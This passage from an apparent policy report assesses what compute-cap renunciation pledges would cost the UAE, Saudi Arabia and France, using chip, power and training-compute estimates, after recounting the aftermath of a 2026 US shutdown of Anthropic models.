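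The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to give the government more early access to its most advanced models for testing. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Chatham House says that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

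### The reaction among allies

The European Union obtained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). But the Finnish MEP Aura Salla thought Europe was better off without such risky models. At the G7, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI.

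Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop held five days after the order, found that people abroad worried mainly about an American "kill switch" and less about the dangerous capabilities that had prompted the order. This matters for any treaty that offers safety in return for abstention, because many of the governments that would have to join fear dependence more than they fear those capabilities.

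The immediate damage was small. AI Frontiers pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open-weight models could do most of the same work, and correctly predicted that Anthropic and the government would settle. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. A longer ban covering several American developers would have been much harder to work around.

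### Relying on someone else's models

The order cut off countries with and without AI developers of their own, so a renunciation pledge would have made no difference on the day. Afterwards, however, a state that had renounced frontier AI could not have responded by building its own. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. In response, Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

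It could still fall back on open-weight models, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models too.

One reply is that suppliers need their foreign customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that the United States can keep its advantage only by becoming the world's default supplier. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that investment in AI assumes rapid adoption. European and Asian customers began looking for steadier suppliers after the ban, according to CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank. AI Frontiers adds that American developers need European talent and data centres, and some allies make parts of the chip supply chain that the industry cannot replace.

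This is a good reason to expect long bans on ordinary commercial models to be rare, but it offers less protection against short ones, because the government makes the decision and the revenue lost is the company's. The June order was also unusually hard to sustain because it covered Anthropic's own researchers. AI Frontiers compared keeping it in place to telling the company to stop developing models. The letter of 26 June removed that problem by exempting foreign staff, and a future order could exempt them from the start. If developers also learn to verify nationality, the government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing Americans.

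Foreign revenue also protects large customers better than small ones. American companies would not easily give up the European market, but a small country's subscriptions hardly matter to them. Stanford FSI doubts that states with nothing the United States wants could get guaranteed access, and warns that even a strong bargaining position may work only once, because suppliers then find alternatives. A state negotiating over a pledge would therefore do better to ask for model weights on its own servers than for a promise of continued service.

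### Verdict

The United States passes both tests at all three caps. Its developers would have to stop work already under way, and no other country could replace them at the same pace.

China clearly passes both tests at the low and middle caps. Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times the computing allowed by the low cap, and a run at the middle cap needs only 2,900 H100s for 100 days, about 0.15% of the country's computing power at the end of 2025. At the frontier cap, China may not yet have a run to cancel, but it still passes the cost test because it would be giving up something it could soon do. Alibaba's investment plan alone is more than three times the $15 billion capital cost of a frontier run. China also passes the effect test, because it is the most likely place outside the United States for a run that large.

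## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building data centres big enough for frontier training, largely with American chips and for American customers. A renunciation pledge from either state could cover the models its own institutions train, the models foreign companies train on its territory, or both. Neither country has a developer near the frontier, so most of the training they could promise to stop would be done by foreign companies.

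### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled the first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would start at 1 gigawatt and eventually reach 5. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, leads the project with American partners. Mubadala, one of the emirate's state funds, backs G42, and Microsoft owns a minority stake.

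The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. The partners announced that G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Reuters reported at the time that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

In early December 2026 the campus was not yet operating. Khazna, a G42 company, had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the buildings were entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation. Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate.

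Existing sites give a rough idea of how many chips the campus could hold. The low estimates below use the ratio of power to computing at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The high estimates use the ratio at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, where Phillips-Robins and colleagues count about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts.

| Part of the campus | Power | Possible H100-equivalents | Status in December 2026 |
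|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 125,000 to 250,000 | Built, in commissioning |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 625,000 to 1.25 million | Contractors preparing the next phase |
| Full campus | 5 GW | 3.1 to 6.3 million | Planned |

If OpenAI filled the first two buildings and used them for a single training run, it could reach the frontier cap in four to eight months. The UAE may therefore soon have a site that can host a frontier run, but the site's tenants would decide whether to conduct one.

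The full campus is much less certain. It could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The campus also lifted the UAE to second place in TRG Datacenters' ranking, which counted planned chips as if they were already running.

### What the UAE trains itself

Abu Dhabi's government has a much smaller computing project. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the American think tank CNAS, lists a government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. Oracle already runs the cloud on infrastructure from G42, and it is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate.

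At 2.5 H100s per chip, the cloud has about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Chips and buildings on that scale would normally cost about $500 million, so most of the budget probably pays for other things. If the government stopped all other work on the cloud, it could reach the middle cap in 29 days and the frontier cap in eight years.

Two state-backed institutions in Abu Dhabi train large models. The Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon series, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence makes K2, which has no connection with Moonshot's Kimi K2. Both publish the weights of their models. They also publish the amount of training data, which makes it possible to estimate the computing with a standard rule of thumb:

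training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Falcon-180B, from September 2023, has 180 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. K2-V2, from December 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both training runs are well above the low cap, and K2-V2's is at half the middle cap.

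The UAE's largest training runs have grown very little. K2-V2 took a third more computing than Falcon-180B had two years earlier, while frontier developers were increasing the computing they used for training about fivefold every year. The university built the first version of K2 Think, its reasoning model, by further training a model from Alibaba.

The institute trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 chips rented through Amazon's cloud. A pledge that applied only to Emirati territory would not cover such a training run if the chips were abroad.

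### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia started later and has put most of its AI plans into one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, set it up in May 2025. Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026).

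The whole country had 467 megawatts of data centres of every kind in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021. Humain's AI projects under way are smaller still:

- In September 2026 it and the developer DataVolt had begun the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- In October it expanded its agreement with Nvidia by up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the company's estimate of about 27,000 chips, with the first due by the end of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027.
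- In November it borrowed up to $667 million from the state's National Infrastructure Fund, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported.

The loan terms show how far construction is behind the targets. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that $293 million is for chips that will use about 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt. Humain is preparing the electricity supply for forty times as much computing as the chip loan covers.

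Much of the capacity is for foreign customers. In the Nvidia expansion, 50 of the 84 megawatts will go to an American customer whom Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The remaining 34 megawatts would hold about 11,000 chips, equivalent to at least 27,000 H100s. These could reach the middle cap in eleven days but would take three years to reach the frontier cap. The Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius is the first customer for Humain's Neom campus, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). xAI announced in November 2025 that it would use a 500-megawatt site that Humain would build.

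Other American companies supply equipment or run their own facilities. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Humain is working with the chip designer AMD and the networking company Cisco, and that Amazon planned to open a Saudi cloud region in 2026.

Humain also develops ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that the Saudi Data and AI Authority started. The version behind Humain's chatbot in 2025 has 34 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb above, training a model of that size on about 5 trillion tokens crosses the low cap. That is less than half of what the K2 team used, so Humain could easily cross the cap if it has not already.

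### What Washington allows

Both countries need American permission for most of their advanced chips. Until July 2026 both were in export control group D:4, which covers countries of concern for missile technology. The United States enforces its licence requirement for AI chips for countries in that group. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. Either company would have needed almost eleven months to complete a training run at the frontier cap with all 35,000 chips, which is longer than Epoch AI thinks any developer has reason to spend on one.

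The UAE has since received much better terms. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, moved it to A:5, a group for close partners, on 10 July. The stated reasons include the UAE's role in the war against Iran. The licence exemption for AI chips covers government agencies, two Emirati companies and a list of American companies with their subsidiaries. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, including MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, although the Commerce Department promises to look favourably on applications involving the company.

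Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, identifies the two Emirati companies as G42 and its cloud business, Core42. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI among the American companies. If G42 and Core42 do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply again to keep their exemption.

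G42 seems to be taking the deadline seriously. Hancock reports that its executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. After such a sale, G42 would still be on Emirati soil, but a pledge that covered only Emirati companies might no longer apply to the country's largest AI company.

Saudi Arabia does not have A:5 status. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

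The United States also limits what both countries can do with China. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China. American guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the requirement applies even if the company will use the chips in the UAE, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

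Chinese companies could still rent chips that somebody else owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre that already does so has 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the deadline is in mid-February 2027. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower export status. A lower status would affect the UAE most because its status has only just been raised.

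These rules already prevent a Gulf government from inviting a Chinese developer to train a large model on American chips. Switching to Huawei would also be difficult. By one estimate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would be enough for about one frontier training run, and a Gulf state that bought those chips could lose its American supply.

None of these rules, however, stops an approved buyer from training a frontier model. An Emirati government agency could legally import the chips and try. The United States would have to respond by withholding further chips, but those already installed would keep working. Installed chips are therefore more dependable than rented access to American models, which the UAE lost along with everyone else in June 2026. But they would soon fall behind newer chips, so Washington could prevent a sustained programme more easily than a single training run.

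### The war and the pace of building

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026. In March, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and services from them were still disrupted in September, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). In April, the Iranian armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed it on a map next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed.

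Stan relays a Reuters report that the UAE is redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites around the country. The options include underground halls, air defences, blast-resistant concrete and putting the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Reuters relied on six unnamed sources and could not establish whether the government had approved the plan or what it would cost.

Splitting up the campus would make it less useful for frontier training, which needs very fast links between chips, but would affect inference much less. The war may therefore push the UAE towards inference, which a renunciation pledge allows.

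Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, estimated the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries, which did not include Saudi Arabia. The UAE ranked first and the United States second before accounting for the war, mainly because of speed. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They modelled the war's effect on investment in separate scenarios.

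| Scenario for the UAE | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No war | None added | 1st of 10, 3.5% above the United States |
| Delay only | 18 months | 4th |
| Short war | 6-month delay; 10% higher non-IT construction costs; yearly insurance at 0.5% of capital spending | 1.7% below the United States |
| Prolonged war | 12-month delay; 20% higher non-IT construction costs; yearly insurance at 1% of capital spending | 6th, 7.8% below the United States |

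A prolonged war does more harm than an 18-month delay, even though it holds up construction for only a year, so insurance and building costs also matter. The insurance assumption may be too low, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million for every $100 million insured, five times the rate in their worst case. Owners might insure only part of a site, and prices may have fallen since, but at close to that rate the UAE would drop further.

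Construction has gone well despite the war. Khazna finished the first two buildings about 19 months after the ceremony in May 2025. If commissioning takes another three months, the project will match Carnegie's peacetime estimate. OpenAI opened the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in 13 months, so even the fastest Gulf project is not especially fast compared with the best American ones.

Humain told Bloomberg in September that it was also on schedule. Its main difficulty is money. The Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on the state, so Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from investors and plans to list its shares by 2029. It would still have to pay for most of its construction at that point.

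### Two versions of the pledge

If both countries signed at the low cap in January 2027, and the pledge covered only their own companies and public institutions, the UAE would have to stop making models the size of Falcon-180B and K2-V2. It would lose little money. Abu Dhabi's government cloud could complete a run the size of K2-V2 in about 15 days. That time would be worth about $14 million at the Carnegie model's price of $10 per chip-hour, and the cloud could earn much the same from other work. The main loss would be the teams at the two institutions, whose researchers would have to work on small models or leave. Saudi Arabia would have to keep ALLaM below the cap, but it would give up less because it has less experience to lose.

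Both countries would keep what Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can realistically control, namely inference, deployment and data.

If the pledge also barred foreign companies from training above the cap in the signatory countries, G42 would lose little as long as OpenAI switched the Abu Dhabi campus to inference. If the tenants left, G42 would have to find new ones. In the Carnegie model, a six-month delay costs an American site $353 million for every 100 megawatts. At that rate, the same delay would cost about $700 million for the first two buildings and $3.5 billion for a full gigawatt.

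| | Pledge covers only its own developers | Pledge also bars foreign training |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Successors to Falcon and K2 above the cap | Up to $700 million more if the first two buildings stand empty for six months |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM models above the cap | Up to $180 million more if the American customer's 50 megawatts stand empty for six months |

The estimates for empty buildings are probably too high, since tenants short of computing power would rather run their models in the Gulf than pay for unused space. The estimates also leave out the diplomatic consequences. The UAE won its export status as a place where American companies could expand. If it barred them from training models there while training continued in the United States, Washington might see little reason to keep the exemption, and losing that would hurt the UAE much more than losing a few months' rent.

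The opposite is true if Washington leads the agreement. Under terms like those in the MIRI draft, the Gulf states would lose access to nearly all future chips if they stayed out, so they would almost certainly sign, though they would have little influence over the terms.

How much the two countries would give up also depends heavily on the level of the cap. At the frontier cap, neither would have to cancel any training that its own institutions could do with the chips they control. Foreign tenants could still train anything below the cap, so only the largest projects would have to go elsewhere.

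### Whether anyone else would notice

If the UAE and Saudi Arabia banned their own large models, frontier AI would not change course. Better open-weight models already exist, and no leading developer depends on Falcon, K2 or ALLaM. Any effect of renunciation would therefore have to come from restricting the foreign companies that use Gulf data centres or from withdrawing Gulf investment in AI.

The tenants could now easily move elsewhere. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi would add less than 1% to the world's computing power as of mid-2026. If the world total is growing from about 35 million to 60 million H100-equivalents in the second half of the year, the two buildings equal one or two days' growth. The average American project takes only two months longer than one in the UAE, and a company with sites in several countries can move a training run without waiting for a new building.

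The full campus would be harder to replace. At 5 gigawatts, it could hold roughly as much computing power as all of China had in mid-2026, and a developer that lost it would have to find that much electricity elsewhere, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Electricity is already the main constraint on new sites in the United States. In the Carnegie model, an extra year's delay moves the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If American grids get more congested, a ban on training in the Gulf would delay developers longer.

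But the rest of the world is building too. Epoch AI guesses that the full campus will have the computing power of 20 million H100s around 2030, based on the more efficient chips of that time. If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, that would be only about 2% of the total at the end of 2029. Growth may well slow, which would make the campus more important, but it would have to slow a great deal before losing one site held back the whole industry.

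The Gulf states may matter more as investors than as hosts for data centres. In November 2026 regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The whole round would pay for the chips and buildings for one or two training runs at the frontier cap. Some Gulf investment comes with regional conditions. Humain says its planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or set up a workforce in the country. A company could meet that condition by running only inference there.

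A promise not to train models would not restrict investment in companies that do. If the UAE stopped training at home, its funds could put even more into American developers. In the May 2025 deal, the UAE already promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. Keeping Gulf capital from frontier developers would require a separate clause on investment. Even then, the leading developers could probably replace the money at a somewhat higher price, since $30 billion is less than 5% of the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies plan to spend on computing in 2026.

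All of this changes if the United States and China have both stopped. The Gulf would then be one of the best places to continue, because it has buildings, power, a large stock of American chips and governments rich enough to recruit the few hundred researchers who matter most. An American pledge could bind OpenAI wherever it operates, but would not automatically bind a local company that took over the hardware. The first two Abu Dhabi buildings alone could complete a run at the frontier cap before an agreement's members had agreed on a response. The members could refuse to supply new chips, which would make the next, larger run difficult but would come too late to stop the first. An inspected Gulf pledge is therefore worth having as part of a joint agreement, though it would achieve very little by itself.

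### Verdict

The UAE passes the cost test at the low cap because it has trained at least two models above that cap. It passes less clearly at the middle cap, since its largest known training run was only half that size, but it has the chips, money and researchers for a bigger one. At the frontier cap, it passes only if the pledge covers foreign tenants, because its own institutions are preparing nothing comparable.

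Saudi Arabia passes the cost test at the low cap and just about passes at the middle cap. Humain will soon have enough chips for a run at the middle cap but has not shown that it would use them for one. Saudi Arabia fails at the frontier cap for now, even with tenants included, because the sites under construction are still small. It will pass if Humain gets close to its 2030 target.

Both countries fail the effect test at all three caps while the United States continues, because a training run moved from Abu Dhabi to Texas would produce the same model. If the United States and China also stop, the UAE passes at every cap because of the chips it will have on its territory. Saudi Arabia would pass at the low and middle caps, and at the frontier cap once it has built a large enough site.

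## France and the European Union programme

Unlike the Gulf states, France has an independent company, Mistral AI, whose main business is training large models. Mistral was founded in Paris in 2023, and a French pledge would apply directly to it. France may also host one of the large computing sites that the European Union is helping to pay for.

### Mistral and its owners

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, this was the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics led the round, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led the previous one. Nvidia and several American venture capital firms also own shares in Mistral.

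Some of the money is public. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the French state investment bank, Bpifrance, also took part. Governments that would have to approve a pledge therefore have a stake in the company it would hurt most.

The round is small by American standards, at about a third of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Mistral has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC. It sells them computing capacity, models to run on their own servers, and help using both. Its main selling point is independence from foreign suppliers, which became more attractive after President Macron warned in June about models that might be switched off overnight.

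### How big a run Mistral has done

Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s and utilisation was 40%, the training run used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twice the middle cap.

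This is probably too high. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Mistral gives a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and only the active ones count when estimating compute by the rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens). By that rule, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have needed about 70 trillion tokens, almost six times as many as the Emirati model K2-V2. A run with 34 trillion tokens would have matched the middle cap exactly. Mixture-of-experts models also tend to use chips less fully than simpler designs do.

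A fair estimate is therefore 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, though the true figure could be slightly lower. That is ten to twenty times the low cap, at or just above the middle cap, and 1 to 2% of the frontier cap.

Mistral's next model, Large 4, will probably be clearly over the middle cap. Mistral trained its predecessor, Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which do about as many operations per second as H100s. The cluster for Large 4 was more than three times as powerful.

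Mistral describes Large 4 as competitive with the strongest open models and far ahead of any other open-weight model from the United States or Europe. It published the weights at the end of October and then claimed the lead among open models in coding and defensive security. If these claims are right, Large 4 is about six or seven months behind the frontier, as are the best Chinese open models. But the comparisons are Mistral's own and, as with Kimi K3, the gap may be wider in difficult work.

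### Mistral's chips

Mistral's main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. In March 2026, seven banks lent the company $830 million to install 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips there. Quartz reported that the site would have a capacity of 44 megawatts and was expected to open in the second quarter of that year. The chips are equivalent to about 34,500 H100s. If Mistral used all the chips for one training run, it could reach the middle cap in a little over eight days and the frontier cap in 2.3 years.

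The chips also have other uses, including model training for Mistral's customers and inference, according to Linklaters, which advised the banks. Gide, Mistral's law firm, says Nvidia will also get computing capacity at the site, which makes Nvidia a shareholder, supplier and customer of Mistral.

Mistral also plans to build 200 megawatts of capacity, according to FCC Singapore's *AI Infrastructure Company Secures $830M Debt Financing to Scale Data Center Capacity*. Some of its expansion will be outside France, as IntuitionLabs mentions a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. If Mistral installed as many chips per megawatt as at Bruyères-le-Châtel, 200 megawatts would power about 157,000 H100-equivalents. It could then reach the frontier cap in six months, but only if it served no customers and ran no experiments during that time.

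### Public machines and the €109 billion

The French state's existing computers are smaller. CNAS lists a new section of the Adastra supercomputer in Montpellier, which cost €25 million and has 112 AMD chips. Each chip is about as fast as an H100, so the section would take more than eight months to reach even the low cap. The other two national machines are Jean Zay and Alice Recoque, which France planned to be in the same class as Germany's JUPITER. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and in July 2026 the EU still treated it as the most powerful of its existing public AI computing centres.

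France has other AI laboratories, such as Kyutai, a Paris non-profit known for speech models. They work on a much smaller scale than Mistral, and the caps would hardly affect them.

The large figures for French AI are for planned investment. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of investment, mostly for data centres and largely from abroad. The United Arab Emirates promised €30 billion to €50 billion, and the Canadian investment company Brookfield promised €20 billion. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia are backing the best-known project, a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris.

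Investors have built only a small part of what they pledged. The €109 billion in pledges would pay for about 4 gigawatts at the cost per gigawatt of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project on Europe and advanced AI, projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, most of it in the Nordic countries. France would therefore have less than 1 gigawatt, or under a quarter of what the pledges would buy, and some of that would have been built without the pledges.

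### The EU gigafactories

The EU opened a call for tenders on 30 July 2026 for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Earlier versions of the plan had four or five. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing agency, set out the terms in its *Tender Specifications* (2026). Four medium sites would each have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, and three large ones at least 100,000 each. Companies would build and own the sites, at an estimated cost of at least €4 billion to €5 billion each. The EU and member states would commit to buying computing time.

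Construction has two phases, and the EU has secured money only for the first. In that phase, a medium site needs only 25,000 H100-equivalents and a large one 40,000. The seven sites together would therefore have 220,000, fewer than a 100-day run at the frontier cap requires. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The EU could add up to €4 billion for the second phase, but this depends on a long-term budget that governments have not yet agreed. Companies would provide about €20 billion of the €30 billion total (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

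The project is still at the bidding stage. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. For the medium sites, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve the spending in their national budgets. Agence Europe expects decisions in early 2027 and the first operations within 18 months of signature. That schedule leaves almost no room for delay, since the Commission is aiming for operations to start in mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

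France has at least two candidates. The better known is AION, a consortium that includes the telecoms group Iliad, its cloud company Scaleway, Orange and the electricity company EDF, as EDF (2026) announced in May. The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* describes a 200-megawatt proposal with more than 288,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times the minimum for a large site. Maddyness (2026) instead reports a first phase of 100 megawatts and an eventual 1 gigawatt, with details undecided. The other candidate, ÆTHER, was in July negotiating for two campuses near Strasbourg, according to ServerNews' *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы* (2026). The two candidates may be competing for a single place, since EuroHPC JU (2026) expects to spread the sites over at least seven member states.

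| Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach the frontier cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium gigafactory, first phase | 25,000 | 0.9 × 10^26 | 3.2 years |
| Mistral at Bruyères-le-Châtel | 34,500 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.3 years |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2 years |
| Medium gigafactory, complete | 75,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 13 months |
| Large gigafactory, complete | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 9.5 months |
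| AION as proposed | 288,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 100 days |

Even the smallest of these sites could pass the middle cap in under two weeks. A standard large gigafactory would take more than nine months to reach the frontier cap, and Epoch AI considers nine months the economic limit for a run. Only AION's proposal is big enough to reach that cap comfortably within the limit, but AION plans to spread its chips over several locations, which would slow training unless the links between them are very fast.

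The owners also have to earn their money back from many customers. Under the tender, they need only make their best efforts to free up one undivided block of chips for exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large model for a public body. American cloud companies may rent part of a site and run their own services there, so a French pledge would have to cover these tenants too, as in Abu Dhabi. Most of the chips will still be American, so Washington could stall the whole programme by withholding them.

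Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that France plans to contribute €100 million. That equals the EU's first-phase payment for one medium site and half the payment for a large one, although several states may share the cost. €100 million would buy the chips and buildings for about 2,300 H100-equivalents.

### A forecast for 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have almost 21 gigawatts of AI computing by 2031 and that France will hold 37% of it, compared with 9% each for Norway and Germany. France's share, almost 8 gigawatts, would be enough for about 17 simultaneous runs at the frontier cap, even with 2025 chips.

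The forecast adds up existing and announced sites of 10 megawatts or more, and assumes that companies will complete most of them and that European policy will stay as ambitious as it is now. Europe 2031 warns that some announced sites may never be built and that others are still secret, and expects these errors to partly cancel out. Unbuilt sites look like the more serious error for France, because a few gigawatt-scale projects make up much of its total. If one or two fall through, France could lose much of its lead.

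Europe's total capacity would have to grow tenfold in five years for the forecast to come true. Its share of world capacity would still be only slightly above 5% in 2031, about the same as now, because Europe 2031 forecasts that world capacity will reach around 370 gigawatts. France's share would be about 2%.

Europe 2031 calls France the largest future "owner" of computing power in Europe, but its database counts sites by location, and Emirati and American investors will own part of what is built there. The forecast is therefore a better guide to what foreign companies could train in France than to what France itself could train.

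### What each cap would take away

Under the low cap, Mistral could no longer train a model like Large 4. A model with 49 billion active parameters would reach the limit after 3.4 trillion tokens, a tenth or less of what Mistral probably used. Mistral could still train small models. An 8-billion-parameter model could be trained on about 20 trillion tokens, enough for a good model of that size. Mistral already sells small models for tasks like reading documents and transcribing speech. Mistral could also rent out its chips and install other developers' open-weight models for its customers.

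That would be a viable business, but a much less valuable one, because any consulting company can install an open-weight model from Alibaba. Investors who paid for "frontier research" would not get it, and many of Mistral's researchers would probably leave for a country without a cap. The banks would be safer than the shareholders, because the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel can earn money from inference.

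The effect of the middle cap depends on who else signs. If only France or the EU signed, Mistral could keep Large 4 and improve it with better data and methods, but the model's successors could not be larger. Chinese developers would keep publishing larger models that Mistral's customers could download. Within a year or two, Mistral would probably have to give up its flagship models, which are its main line of work.

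Mistral might gain if everyone signed the agreement. Its largest training run is already about as big as the cap allows, so American and Chinese developers would have to limit all new runs to about the same size. They could still sell the stronger models they had trained before the agreement, but this advantage would shrink as methods improved, unless the agreement also restricted research.

The frontier cap would bar France from training runs it aspires to but cannot yet carry out. Mistral's largest run used at most a fiftieth of the limit, and its latest funding round would cover less than a quarter of the $15 billion in chips and buildings that a run at the limit requires. But the cap is fixed and Mistral is growing. With 200 megawatts of its own or a place in an AION-sized gigafactory, Mistral could be capable of such a run around 2028. A permanent pledge signed today would therefore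 restrict France little at first and considerably more a few years later.

France would also lose some standing, especially if the agreement exempted the United States and China. It is one of the five states that kept their nuclear weapons under the NPT, but an agreement with those exemptions would put it among the states that renounce frontier AI.

### Whether France could sign alone

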